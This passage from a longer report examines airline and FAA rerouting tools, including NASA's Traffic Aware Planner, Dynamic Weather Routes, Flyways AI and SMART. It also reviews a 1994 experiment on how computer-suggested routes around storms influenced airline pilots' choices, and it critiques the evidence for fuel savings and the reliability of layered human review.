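The ceiling could also be much less than 5,000 feet above the storm top, even though the server added a margin of that size, because it measured tops in steps of 5,000 feet. The storm top in the worked example is at 34,000 feet. If each contour encloses the area where echoes reach at least the contour's height, as contours normally do, the storm reaches the 30,000-foot contour but not the 35,000-foot one. Its ceiling is therefore 35,000 feet, only 1,000 feet above the actual top. The program would treat FL370 as clear, although the old rule of thumb calls for a higher level. For a storm top just below 35,000 feet, the margin almost disappears.

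The sideways margin was much smaller than the FAA recommends for severe storms. With 5 nautical miles on each side, the program could route an aircraft through a gap only slightly wider than 10 nautical miles, while the FAA recommends at least 40 miles between intense echoes. NASA chose its margins after preliminary feedback from airline pilots and expected crews to widen them where necessary.

The program also used SIGMETs, which are warnings of hazardous weather over a large area. The server applied them only to parts of a route that the aircraft would reach at least 70 minutes later. Lewis and colleagues explain that radar is usually more accurate for the next hour, and that a large warning area could needlessly rule out good routes. This makes sense for storms, but some SIGMETs warn of severe turbulence in clear air, which weather radar cannot detect. A SIGMET for such turbulence would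 block a route that reached the area in 80 minutes but not one that reached it in 40.

NASA set the severity thresholds for these warnings with advice from its airline partner. Ground staff could change them, but pilots could not. None of the pilot's settings affected what the program counted as a storm, and the program did not account for the chance that a forecast was wrong. Whoever configured the server had therefore already decided much of the trade-off between fuel and risk.

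The version Alaska Airlines used also lacked data from the aircraft's own weather radar. NASA tried to add this data on a research aircraft, but the prototype could read only the image on the pilot's radar display, so if the pilot tilted the antenna to look at a different altitude, the blocks changed too.

### Tests with pilots and controllers

Airline pilots tried the program in a simulator at the University of Iowa in August 2013 and October 2014, and on a small turboprop in November 2013 and June 2015. After NASA redesigned the display, the pilots rated it easy to understand and useful, and reported a low workload. Using it did not reduce their awareness of normal cockpit operations. These results suggest that pilots can use the program, but do not establish whether they would notice a bad suggestion.

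During the 2015 flights, the test pilots made 36 requests to controllers, who refused eight and approved nine after a delay, Idris, Enea and colleagues (2017) report in *Assessment of Air Traffic Controller Acceptability of Aircrew Route Change Requests*. These figures are a poor guide to how often controllers would accept the program's suggestions, because only seven of the requests came from the program. Researchers had scripted the others, mostly to create difficulties such as flying along the boundary between two controllers' sectors.

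The researchers also interviewed 50 controllers at centres in Atlanta and Jacksonville. Most said they refuse fewer than 10% of pilots' requests. Their most common reason for refusing was conflicting traffic, followed by air traffic procedures, workload, and major flows of arrivals and departures. On average, they would accept 7.5 additional waypoints when workload was low but only 2.5 when it was high, so the program's limit of two suited them.

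Pilots had more trouble with the display of weather. The first version showed none, so they could not see why the program had avoided a more direct path. NASA added simple shapes for the storm blocks and asked ten pilots how to improve them. The pilots wanted to view the weather at different altitudes and asked for the shapes to include lighter rain around heavier rain. They also wanted the program to put routes on the upwind side of a storm first, whereas it gave prominence to the route that saved the most.

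Alaska Airlines pilots complained that the blue storm shapes looked exactly like lakes in one of their other apps, so NASA replaced the blue with a pattern. The display also showed current and forecast storms together, so a route could appear to cross a storm that would be gone by the time the aircraft arrived. NASA added a slider that let pilots move forward in time and see the storms along with the aircraft's expected position. Fixes like these help pilots catch mistakes, because they need to understand the shapes to compare the program's storms with their own radar.

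### The Alaska Airlines evaluation

The program began running on Alaska Airlines passenger flights in September 2017, before pilots saw or used its advice. *Initial Implementation and Operational Use of TASAR in Alaska Airlines Flight Operations*, by Wing, Burke and colleagues, describes several faults that these flights revealed. For example, small fluctuations in the speed data made the program keep discarding its suggestions. Engineers fixed the faults and found that the program's fuel predictions were about as accurate as those in the airline's flight plans. They checked the incoming data, the hardware, and the fuel and time predictions, but did not compare the storm blocks with the weather that aircraft encountered.

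The evaluation ran from 24 July 2018 to 30 April 2019 on three Boeing 737-900ERs (Henderson, Wing and Ballard, 2019, *Alaska Airlines TASAR Operational Evaluation*). It included 119 flights, according to Defense Daily's *NASA Langley Technology Selected as R&D 100 Winner*. Crews find some shortcuts without help, so NASA matched flights on which crews made requests based on the program's advice to similar flights on which the program ran hidden from them. NASA then compared how much each flight improved on its original plan.

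| Who operated the program | Fuel saved, flights of 2 to 4 hours | Fuel saved, flights of over 4 hours | Fuel saved, all flights of over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Alaska pilot in a front seat | 67.8 gallons | 131.0 gallons | 74.5 gallons |
| All operators | 29.3 gallons | 57.1 gallons | 38.9 gallons |

Flights saved an average of 38.9 gallons of fuel overall, or roughly 260 pounds, which this aircraft burns in about two and a half minutes. That is less than NASA's rough estimate from simulations of 400 to 500 pounds per flight. The savings varied widely, and many flights saved close to nothing.

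On 76% of the flights, someone operated the program from the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit, and passed suggestions to the crew. These operators included interns and NASA researchers. When a trained Alaska pilot operated it from a front seat, the average saving was almost twice the overall figure. Underwood and Ballard suggest that pilots may use the program differently when they are responsible for it. The difference could also have other causes, such as the pilots' training or the routes they flew.

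Underwood and Ballard also estimated how much fuel the whole fleet could save. For Alaska, their figures imply about 26,000 gallons per aircraft per year, more than double the 8,000 to 12,000 gallons that an earlier simulation study, *Annualized TASAR Benefit Estimate for Alaska Airlines Operations*, forecast. The higher figure depends on the trial's average savings holding across the fleet and does not account for aircraft competing for the same shortcuts.

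### What "advisory only" leaves out

Lewis and colleagues state that using the program does not change the crew's responsibilities, and that crews must check its advice by their normal methods. This is correct as a description of formal authority. The program could not change the aircraft's path, and the captain and the controller could each refuse a suggestion. If the tablet failed, the flight continued on its existing clearance.

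But a program can influence a decision without having authority over it. The pilot saw at most three of the hundreds of candidates that the program considered each minute, with one marked as the best. If the storm model wrongly ruled out a good route, the pilot might never think of it, and a bad route that the model wrongly allowed could appear with a green border and an attractive fuel saving. A 1994 experiment, covered later, provides evidence that advice can change what pilots choose. The fuel savings at Alaska also depended on influence, since they came only from changes that crews would not otherwise have requested.

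NASA hoped that this influence would grow. Wing (2019), in *The TASAR Project*, expected a "significant culture change" in which crews would shift from following flight plans to actively managing their routes. In the longer term, he envisaged authority over routes moving to aircraft operators. The tool could prepare crews for new roles even if it left all formal roles unchanged at first.

Advice about distant storms was also harder for crews to check. A weather radar set to a range of 200 nautical miles covers less than half an hour of flight at 450 knots, while the program used storm forecasts up to two hours ahead. For storms beyond radar range, the crew would have to rely on ground-based weather information or ask the dispatcher. They would usually have time to correct a mistake once the storm came into range, but by then a detour might be longer.

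Calling the program advisory also reduced the scrutiny it needed. Lewis and colleagues write that NASA limited its functions to avoid a certification process too demanding for a research project. They describe the server that defined the storms as a placeholder, not intended for regular use. Lighter scrutiny is reasonable if crews check every suggestion carefully, but it becomes riskier as they come to trust the program, and one purpose of its weather display was to build trust. NASA considered letting pilots adjust the size of the margins around storms.

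### From prototype to product

In April 2019, the aviation software company APiJET announced a partnership with Alaska Airlines to develop the technology, and in November APiJET obtained NASA's first commercial licence for it. Alaska aimed to install the tool across its fleet. APiJET has since marketed it as Digital Winglets, including in *Digital Winglets/TASAR offers airlines significant CO2 reduction opportunities today*. NASA and Alaska also planned to connect the cockpit tool with dispatchers' rerouting software, so that dispatchers could examine a proposed change before the pilot requested it.

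## Rerouting tools for dispatchers and traffic managers

Pilots could take a suggestion from the Traffic Aware Planner straight to a controller. Many reroutes around storms instead begin on the ground, where someone at the airline has to notice a better route. The dispatcher and the captain then have to agree to it, and the controller has to clear it. Each of them can stop the change, but some of them lack the information to judge it.

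### Searching for outdated detours

Airlines file flight plans at least 45 minutes before an aircraft leaves the gate. If forecasts show storms, dispatchers and FAA traffic managers choose routes that stay well clear of them. The weather then changes, and on stormy days the staff are often too busy to notice that a detour is no longer needed. NASA built Dynamic Weather Routes to find flights on these unnecessary detours. McNally, Sheth and colleagues (2013) describe the tool in *Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines*.

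The tool continuously searched the airspace of Fort Worth Center, one of the 22 FAA facilities that control traffic between airports, for flights with a large change of course in their plans. It calculated whether flying directly to a later point on the route would save at least five minutes, allowing for the wind. If a storm blocked the direct path, the software added one or two waypoints to go around it. It defined storms using the Convective Weather Avoidance Model, which estimates how likely pilots are to avoid an area. The list of proposals updated every 12 seconds, and a sound alerted staff when a new flight appeared on it.

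Dynamic Weather Routes issued an alert when a flight could save time, so a flight heading towards a growing storm might never appear on its list. Evans, Sridhar and McNally point out in *Improving Operational Acceptability of Dynamic Weather Routes Through Analysis of Commonly Used Routings* that most other research tools issue an alert when a flight has to change course to avoid weather.

This also changes what happens when no one responds. In the worked example, a crew that did not respond stayed at an altitude the storm might reach. Here, if no one answered an alert, the flight usually stayed on a route with a wide margin around the weather. Ignoring a good proposal wasted fuel and time, but accepting a bad one could give up margin the flight needed.

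### From the alert to the clearance

In July 2012, NASA installed the display in a weather planning area at American Airlines' operations centre in Fort Worth. Staff there could not judge the routes without knowing what else was happening, so nine days later NASA moved the display to the desk on the main operations floor where the airline's air traffic control coordinators deal with the FAA.

In an alert on 13 October 2012, the software proposed that a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Portland fly to Grand Junction, Colorado, by way of one extra waypoint, which could save 11.7 minutes. Four people had to approve a proposal like this.

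| Who | How they could stop the reroute | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| Airline coordinator | Reject it, or cancel it for now | The full display, with the modelled storms, time saved, traffic conflicts and congestion |
| Dispatcher | Decline to send it to the crew | A printout of the display, and the dispatcher's own information about the flight |
| Captain | Decline to request it | A message proposing the route, the aircraft's weather radar and the view outside |
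| Controller | Refuse it or clear a different route | The crew's request and the traffic in the area |

The coordinator could also change the route on the screen and see how this affected the time saved and the distance from the weather. The coordinator then carried the printout to the dispatcher. The proposal eventually reached the controller as a radio request, with little of the reasoning behind it. Sometimes the coordinator telephoned Fort Worth's traffic managers so that they could object before the crew heard about the route.

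NASA and the FAA also agreed on limits to protect controllers from extra work. The airline would not request reroutes for flights leaving Dallas/Fort Worth until they were above FL240 and at least 100 nautical miles away. It also would not request reroutes for flights that were in an overloaded sector, or that the new route would take into one within 30 minutes. A sector is the block of airspace that one controller or small team handles.

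Every handover took time, and the potential saving usually shrank as the aircraft flew on. In one case it fell from 2.9 minutes to 1.2 before the new route took effect. In others, the delay before anyone first examined the proposal reduced the potential savings by about 10 minutes. NASA later started the proposed routes about five minutes ahead of the aircraft to leave time for approvals. *Integration of Dynamic Weather Routes Automation with Air/Ground Data Communications*, by McNally, Gong and Sahlman, suggests sending reroutes digitally, which could greatly reduce the work of communicating them by voice.

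### Potential savings and actual savings

Most proposals never reached a pilot. The table combines McNally and colleagues' results for the first three months with results from *Dynamic Weather Routes* (McNally 2013) for a longer period that includes those months.

| American Airlines flights | 31 July to 31 October 2012 | 31 July 2012 to 5 November 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| The software proposed a reroute | 637 | 6,112 |
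| Staff evaluated it | 156 | 1,361 |
| Staff accepted it | 71 | 808 |
| NASA attributed a saving to the tool | 11 | 260 |

Over the longer period, staff evaluated only 22% of the proposals, mainly because the desk was short of people. They rejected 104 outright and cancelled 449, an option meant for routes that might become acceptable later. Together, the proposals could have saved 38,882 minutes, and the accepted ones 4,403. NASA attributed savings of 1,241 minutes to the tool, about 3% of the total potential. According to McNally, accepted routes did not lead to clearances mainly because they conflicted with streams of arriving aircraft or required coordination with neighbouring centres.

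In the best-known result, 526 American Airlines flights saved 3,290 minutes between January 2013 and September 2014, or about six minutes each. Evans and colleagues report that staff accepted 65% of the proposals they reviewed, and that an actual saving followed within 30 minutes for 40% of the accepted proposals. About a quarter of the reviewed proposals therefore led to a saving. The potential savings for 2013 were much larger, at about 100,000 minutes across 15,000 flights, even after subtracting what flights already saved without the tool. However, that figure covers every airline's flights in the area, while the trial involved only American, whose staff did not use the tool constantly.

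Even the actual savings may partly reflect changes that would have happened anyway. For the first three months, NASA counted a saving only if staff had noted a request for the route and the flight plan then changed. For the longer period, it assumed that the tool caused any change made after staff accepted a proposal. This assumption can be wrong. During the trial, a coordinator accepted similar reroutes for four flights on the same path, but no dispatcher was available to pass them on. The third flight received almost the same reroute from Fort Worth Center anyway and saved 7.6 minutes. The other three flew their original routes.

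Comparisons with flights that did not use the tool are more informative. On 16 heavy-storm days when American's staff used the tool actively, the airline's flights achieved 25% of their potential savings, compared with 15% on 18 similar days when staff used it little or not at all. NASA did not assign the days at random, so differences in weather or staffing may explain part of the gap. *Dynamic Weather Routes: Two Years of Operational Testing at American Airlines* reports that American's flights saved about 20% more than other airlines' flights when the tool was in use.

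NASA also checked whether staff paid attention to congestion. The software displayed congestion but did not exclude congested routes, so staff had to. NASA told them not to accept routes with congestion in the next 30 minutes. Of the 83 routes they rated acceptable, only two led into a congested sector within that time according to an early summary, or three according to the full paper by McNally and colleagues. Ten of the 83 would have met congestion at some point when the actual flight did not, and eight would have avoided congestion that the actual flight met. The result shows that staff could apply a clear rule to information on the screen, but not that they could find an error in that information.

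Evans and colleagues found that controllers changed most of the routes that reached them, so the flight plan amendments usually did not exactly match what dispatchers had accepted. They also found that controllers may care more than dispatchers about how often aircraft have flown a route before, and proposed replacing the software's routes with familiar ones nearby. The changes show that the controllers' approval was more than a formality. They also mean that the dispatcher had often assessed the weather on a slightly different route from the one flown, and the crew had to check the new one.

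### Flyways AI at Alaska Airlines

American's trial was a research project, but other airlines now use similar software every day. In 2021, Alaska Airlines became the first to use Flyways AI, which it helped Air Space Intelligence develop. Delta and United have since become customers. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes how Flyways combines data on traffic, wind and weather, predicts how conditions will develop during a flight, and suggests routes that might be more efficient. The dispatcher can explore the options and chooses the route, which puts Flyways at the "recommends" level of the authority ladder.

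Alaska says Flyways saves it tens of thousands of hours in the air and roughly a million gallons of fuel a year, but these figures are hard to reconcile. Alaska's Boeing 737-900ERs burned about 930 gallons an hour in the Traffic Aware Planner trial, and at that rate a million gallons would last only about 1,100 hours. The figures may cover different periods or count savings differently.

Neither figure measures how carefully dispatchers check the suggestions. Rose does not report what share they accept. That number would help, but a high share could mean either that the suggestions are good or that dispatchers have stopped examining them. Comparing the suggestions that dispatchers rejected with the weather that followed would be more informative.

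Alaska's dispatchers were sceptical of Flyways at first. Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's network operations control, said it took a while to convince them that it was a decision aid and would not "run rogue and make weird decisions", but that they accepted it fairly quickly once they saw its results. Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, described this as a change of habit for dispatchers, who had used static displays for 10 or 20 years and now had to make decisions from a prediction. Good results are a sensible reason to trust a tool in ordinary conditions, but they are weaker evidence of how it will handle unusual storms, where a dispatcher's doubts would be most useful.

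### What the FAA began using in autumn 2026

In June 2026, the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a contract for two systems. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* values the contract at nearly $876 million over 12 years. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) is meant to support the FAA's Command Center, which manages air traffic across the country. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) is an enhancement within FMDS that predicts congestion and recommends changes to schedules and routes. The FAA's *Modern Skies* (2026) describes SMART mainly as a way to coordinate flights before they depart, and localised reroutes around severe weather as a function of FMDS.

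SMART began limited operations on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. That day, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the agency was starting to make "subtle trajectory changes" and to send weather advisories to the Command Center. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA had extended SMART to all 22 en route centres by mid-November.

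According to Davis in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, the FAA says SMART helped reroute roughly 180 flights in the Washington phase. That is fewer than four flights a day over about seven weeks. The FAA says each flight saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel. As the American Airlines trial showed, such savings mean little without an estimate of what the flights would have saved anyway.

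SMART has no authority to change a flight's route. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* quotes the FAA as saying that SMART cannot take control of an aircraft or replace controllers. According to Nelson's *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers*, specialists in Washington validate the data, the recommendation passes through the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, and the local facility's leadership accepts or rejects it.

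Officials have sometimes named different people as the final decision-makers. In an interview in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), Buckendorf says the decision belongs to traffic managers and that controllers remain in charge of keeping aircraft apart. The FAA said that controllers remain responsible for every final choice, according to WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026). The difference matters if a reroute goes wrong, because a traffic manager may have assessed its effect on congestion, while a controller may have checked only for conflicts with nearby aircraft.

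A few days before the launch, airlines also did not know whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool panicked industry* (2026), which cites Politico's reporting. Dispatchers and captains can still legally refuse an unsafe flight or route, but refusing a plan the FAA has already approved is different from choosing among suggestions, as Alaska's dispatchers do. Bedford had told senators earlier in the year that the FAA needed to manage traffic itself rather than let airlines schedule "however they want". SMART could therefore return to the FAA some of the initiative in route planning that airlines gained under management by exception.

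### Objections from controllers and lawmakers

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not assess its effect on controllers, according to TPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Dave Riley, a retired controller cited in the same article, did not expect the tool to be dangerous, since controllers would still separate aircraft, but he doubted that it would do much about the shortage of controllers.

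On the day SMART began, Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, called on the FAA to suspend it. He said he had learned that controllers had no training on it before its adoption at local airports, according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*. In October, more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause SMART until it answered questions about testing and oversight. Most Democrats on the House transportation committee also asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. They worried that SMART could interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information", as FedScoop reports in *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

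Officials replied that SMART had been tested in phases and that employees had received training before the national expansion. They also said it uses predictive machine learning rather than generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Invented text is therefore unlikely to be a problem, but a predictive model can still get a storm's location wrong. Because the union was not involved in the project, the controllers' representatives had no chance to point out which recommendations would be hard to check or would arrive at a bad moment, though this does not prove that the FAA tested SMART poorly.

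The FAA's main defence is that SMART is a planning tool and that people review everything it recommends. FedScoop notes that SMART is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. But a route chosen to save time can bring an aircraft closer to a storm, so the route's safety depends on what the reviewers can detect.

### Several approvals, one forecast

The American Airlines trial shows some of the errors that reviewers catch. Staff rejected routes that crossed streams of arriving aircraft, conflicted with FAA reroutes already in force, or led through congested sectors. In these cases, they used knowledge of local traffic and procedures that the software either lacked or did not treat as a limit. Staff also rejected routes for passing too close to weather. Two people can disagree about a route even when they use the same forecast, because one wants a wider margin. But neither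 would have a reason to object to a route through a storm that the forecast missed.

SMART could make this problem worse by giving airlines and the FAA the same data. According to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, they often plan with different data, and SMART gives them "a single shared real-time picture" of conditions. Sharing information can prevent cases like the one Smith and colleagues described, in which a crew and a controller agreed on a change that the dispatcher's data showed to be dangerous. However, the dispatcher could have caught that mistake only because the dispatcher had different data. If everyone uses the same forecast, they can't discover its errors by comparing it with another. An airline that checked a SMART reroute with Flyways would have the same problem if both products relied on the same forecast.

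An invented example shows how much a shared forecast can weaken review. Suppose software proposes 100 bad reroutes, of which 60 conflict with traffic or local procedures and 40 lead into storms that the forecast has misplaced. Three reviewers on the ground each catch half of the traffic and procedural conflicts that reach them, but none of the misplaced storms, because they all use that same forecast. On average, 7.5 of the 60 conflicts get through (60 × ½ × ½ × ½), along with all 40 reroutes into misplaced storms, so about 48 bad reroutes reach the crew. If each reviewer could independently catch half of both kinds of error, only about 13 would.

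A fourth reviewer with the same forecast would stop about four more of the 48, while one with a separate source of weather information, who caught half of both kinds, would stop about 24.

In practice, reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent, even on traffic. Someone who knows that two other people will examine a route may look at it less carefully, and someone who receives an approved route may assume that others have already checked the weather. All of them also see the software's proposal before forming their own view, and a 1994 experiment with pilots and dispatchers suggests that this can affect their judgement.

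NASA used the reasons for refusal to improve Dynamic Weather Routes. It made the software reject gaps between storms narrower than a set width, such as 25 nautical miles, and show which flights were already subject to FAA reroutes. It also began working on a filter for routes through busy arrival sectors. Such improvements save reviewers time, but a larger share of the remaining bad proposals will come from forecast errors, which reviewers are least able to detect. The aircraft's own radar gives the crew separate evidence, but its range is short, so they may first see the storm long after the people on the ground approved the route.

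## A 1994 experiment: pilots shown a poor route through storms

People who see a computer's proposal before forming their own view may judge it differently from people who start with an empty map. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy tested this with 30 airline pilots. Each pilot rerouted four simulated flights around storms, and on one of them the computer's suggestion was poor. The software could not change a route by itself, and no pilot had to accept its advice. Because every pilot had the same authority, the experiment measured only how the software influenced their choices.

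### Three versions of one planning tool

The pilots used a program called the Flight-Planning Test Bed. Its designers explain in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems* that they first studied how five airline crews planned routes in a simulator. One screen showed a map with the aircraft, its route and either the current weather or the forecast for an hour later. A second screen listed the winds, turbulence and altitudes along the route, and compared the arrival time and remaining fuel for up to four routes. The program simulated the speed and fuel consumption of a Boeing 757, according to *Enroute Flight Planning*, a progress report on the project (Smith and McCoy, 1991).

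The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each version of the program. The sketching group built a route by clicking on one waypoint after another, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The request group could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them. The automatic group had all these tools, and the computer also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case that avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation. The researchers told this group they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

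In all three versions, the computer treated the forecast as certain. This made it brittle, meaning it could fail in situations its design did not account for, such as a storm that grew or moved more than forecast. The researchers knew about this flaw and chose Case 3 to expose it.

All 30 pilots solved the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made each choice.

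| Case | Choice | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took the computer's route close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Did not take the faster northern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Took the poor route between two severe cells | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Went north of the storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | Went south of the storm | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | Flew over the storm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Two cases in which the computer's route was reasonable

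In Case 1, a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, faced a solid line of thunderstorms with tops at 37,000 feet. The aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000 feet, so it had to go around them. All 30 pilots went north, but they kept different distances from the storm. The computer's route turned back towards the destination early and passed close to the storm's forecast edge. Almost all the pilots who could get a suggestion from the computer took this route, while six of the ten pilots in the sketching group stayed farther north.

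Case 1 shows that pilots with the same forecast can leave different margins depending on how they arrive at a route. It is not evidence that the suggestion did harm, because Layton and colleagues considered all of these routes reasonable. Sketching pilots talked about what would happen if the storm moved farther north than forecast. Most of the others looked at the suggested line on a map of the whole country, saw that it cleared the storm, and accepted it. Four of the sketching pilots drew routes both north and south of the storm, but none of the other 20 pilots worked out more than one direction in detail.

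Two of the pilots who sketched turned off the original route later than they should have, which used more fuel. The computer easily found the efficient turning point.

The researchers had predicted that suggestions would make pilots think less about errors in the forecast, but they had not expected this in Case 1. They admitted making much the same mistake as the pilots, because they had not considered how uncertainty about the storm might affect the choice of route. General principles had not been enough for them to foresee the problem, so they concluded that designers need to predict what people will do in each specific scenario and then test those predictions.

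Case 2 showed the advantages of the computer. A flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, could pass north or south of a line of storms. The southern storm cell looked smaller, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern route had tailwinds. Four of the sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind map.

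Most of the request group did not open it either. Only three looked at the winds, yet nine went north, so at least six chose the better route without checking what made it better. This did no harm in Case 2, but a pilot who works this way is unlikely to notice when the computer's route is the worse one.

### The poor suggestion

In Case 3, a flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, met storms scattered over a large area, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet. The aircraft was again limited to 33,000 feet. The computer's eastern route ran between two large, severe cells and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and the two cells could have grown together while the aircraft was between them. A western route was safer, although it would have taken the aircraft through some rain and turbulence.

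The computer proposed the dangerous eastern route because its limits, set for the smoothest flight, allowed no turbulence or precipitation. That route passed between severe cells and left the least room for error, but the forecast map showed neither turbulence nor precipitation in the gap. The computer offered the western route only if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation.

Four pilots in the automatic group took the eastern route, compared with three in the request group and one in the sketching group. According to Smith and McCoy, all four in the automatic group judged it a very poor choice when they reviewed the options afterwards. They knew enough to reject the route but had not used that knowledge when they chose.

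Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the request group. One pilot who took the eastern route had first sketched a western one. He found moderate turbulence forecast at altitudes up to 29,000 feet along its last third, so he rejected it and went back to the computer's suggestion. A pilot in the request group found similar turbulence on his own western route, but he planned to fly that part at a higher altitude. He chose the western route and accepted that he might have to change it as the weather developed.

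The one sketching pilot who took the eastern route had seen no suggestion that could mislead him. He chose one waypoint at a time, picking whichever looked farther from the nearest storm, and never compared complete routes. He was also looking at the forecast map while planning the first part of the flight. That map showed storms south of Pueblo, Colorado, blocking the way west, but the map of current weather showed none there.

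Other sketching pilots avoided the gap but had trouble finding an efficient route. Two of them made six attempts before the one they chose, and that many could use up much of the ten minutes available in the worked example. Another went around the eastern side of the storms and burned 24% more fuel than the western route would have needed.

### When pilots disagreed about the risk

Case 4 had no clearly wrong answer. A flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans was heading for an isolated storm near Dallas that was moving slowly north-east. The northern route was shorter but passed downwind of the storm, on the side it was moving towards, which pilots normally avoid. The southern route took three minutes longer and used 368 pounds (about 2%) more fuel.

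The storm top was at 28,000 feet, low enough for the aircraft to fly over, but the aircraft would have met turbulence there, and the storm could have grown quickly. Only one pilot in each group chose to fly over it. Seventeen pilots went north and ten went south, with small differences between the groups. One pilot who went north had noticed that the storm was moving that way, but decided that either direction would work and took the one that used less fuel.

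Layton and colleagues saw this as a reason to let pilots explore routes themselves even when the computer suggests some. A pilot who values a wide margin may reject a route that another pilot would sensibly accept. The experiment could not establish whether the pilots disagreed because they had different priorities or because they made different predictions about the storm. A designer would need to know which, because better weather information might settle a disagreement about the storm but not one about how much fuel a wider margin is worth.

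### Why looking at alternatives was not enough

Layton and colleagues considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation because it describes the result without identifying what a designer should change. They traced the difference in Case 1 to a single waypoint. The sketching pilots had to choose the next leg from there, so they zoomed in on the map to see the available routes. One led towards the destination, close to the forecast storm, and another continued farther north. Seeing the storm's edge as they chose, they began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The pilots who received a complete route did not have to make that choice, so they had no particular reason to look at that part of the map.

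In Case 3, the researchers found two habits that led pilots to the poor route. Some pilots rejected the western route because of turbulence alone, without fully comparing the two routes. They then accepted the computer's suggestion, the eastern route, by default and did not examine what could go wrong with it. This only partly fits the usual description of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. These pilots did search, but they did not weigh the evidence against both routes equally.

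As a remedy, Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer show the best route of each kind, such as one north of a storm and one south of it, and let the pilot choose. They thought having to choose would lead pilots to examine the weather along each route. They also warned that pilots might consider only the routes on the screen and miss a better one.

Their own results give another reason for caution, because several pilots in the automatic group saw both a western and an eastern route and still chose the eastern one. The display showed moderate turbulence on the western route and none on the eastern, so the worse route looked better. Offering more routes would not have corrected this unless the display also showed how each would be affected if the storms moved or grew. The researchers also proposed a more direct remedy, in which the computer would warn the pilot when a route passes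 too close to a developing storm, or not suggest such a route at all.

In Case 1, six pilots who sketched routes guarded against a forecast error without a second forecast. They could not know where the storm would go, but they knew that forecasts can be wrong, so they left more room. The invented example of 100 bad reroutes, by contrast, assumed that reviewers who share a forecast cannot catch its errors. Someone who plans a route from the beginning may add protection that someone who approves a finished route does not.

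### How much ten pilots per group can prove

People most often conclude from the experiment that the automatic version made pilots more likely to choose a poor route. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor route, which is correct but compares four pilots with one.

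Researchers use Fisher's exact test to check whether a difference between small groups could be due to chance. If the two versions had no effect on the choice, a difference at least as large as four against one would arise about 30% of the time (two-sided *p* ≈ 0.30). Researchers usually want this figure below 5%. With one poor choice in the sketching group, the automatic group would have needed seven poor choices to meet that standard. Combining the request and automatic groups, which gives seven of 20 against one of ten, lowers the figure only to about 21% (*p* ≈ 0.21).

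The estimate of 40% is also imprecise, because four pilots out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. If the true rates were 10% and 40%, an experiment would need more than 30 pilots in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Layton and colleagues gave significance levels for the route choices in Cases 1 and 2, but not in Case 3. The result in Case 1 is strong, with a *p* of about 0.005 for the comparison between the two sketching pilots who took the computer's route and the nine in the automatic group. For Case 2, the researchers reported a *p* of 0.044, but they used a chi-square test, which is unreliable with numbers this small. An exact test on the same three groups gives about 0.09. The evidence that suggestions helped pilots find the faster route is therefore also uncertain, though less so than the evidence that they led pilots into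 the gap.

The figures for the request group are also inconsistent. Smith and McCoy's progress report, written when the researchers had tested 27 pilots, gives the same four out of ten for the automatic group and one out of seven for the sketching group. But it gives none out of nine for the request group, and the final count is three out of ten. One more pilot could have raised the total only to one. The researchers may have corrected an error or changed how they classified some routes. Either way, the request group's result in Case 3 deserves less weight than the other two groups' results.

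A suggestion clearly changed which route pilots chose and how much they thought about forecast errors. It is plausible that a suggestion also leads more pilots to accept a dangerous route, because the recordings of their reasoning show how this could happen. But eight poor choices among 30 pilots are too few to show how large the effect is, so "four times as many" is not a reliable estimate.

The setting also limits the evidence. *An empirical evaluation of computer-based tools to aid in enroute flight planning* (1992) describes the test bed as a part-task simulation, which means it reproduced the planning but not the rest of the flight. Each pilot worked alone, with no dispatcher and no aircraft to fly. On a real flight, the crew would probably have seen the two severe cells on their own radar before entering the gap, but they would also have had less time to study the maps.

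### The same test with dispatchers

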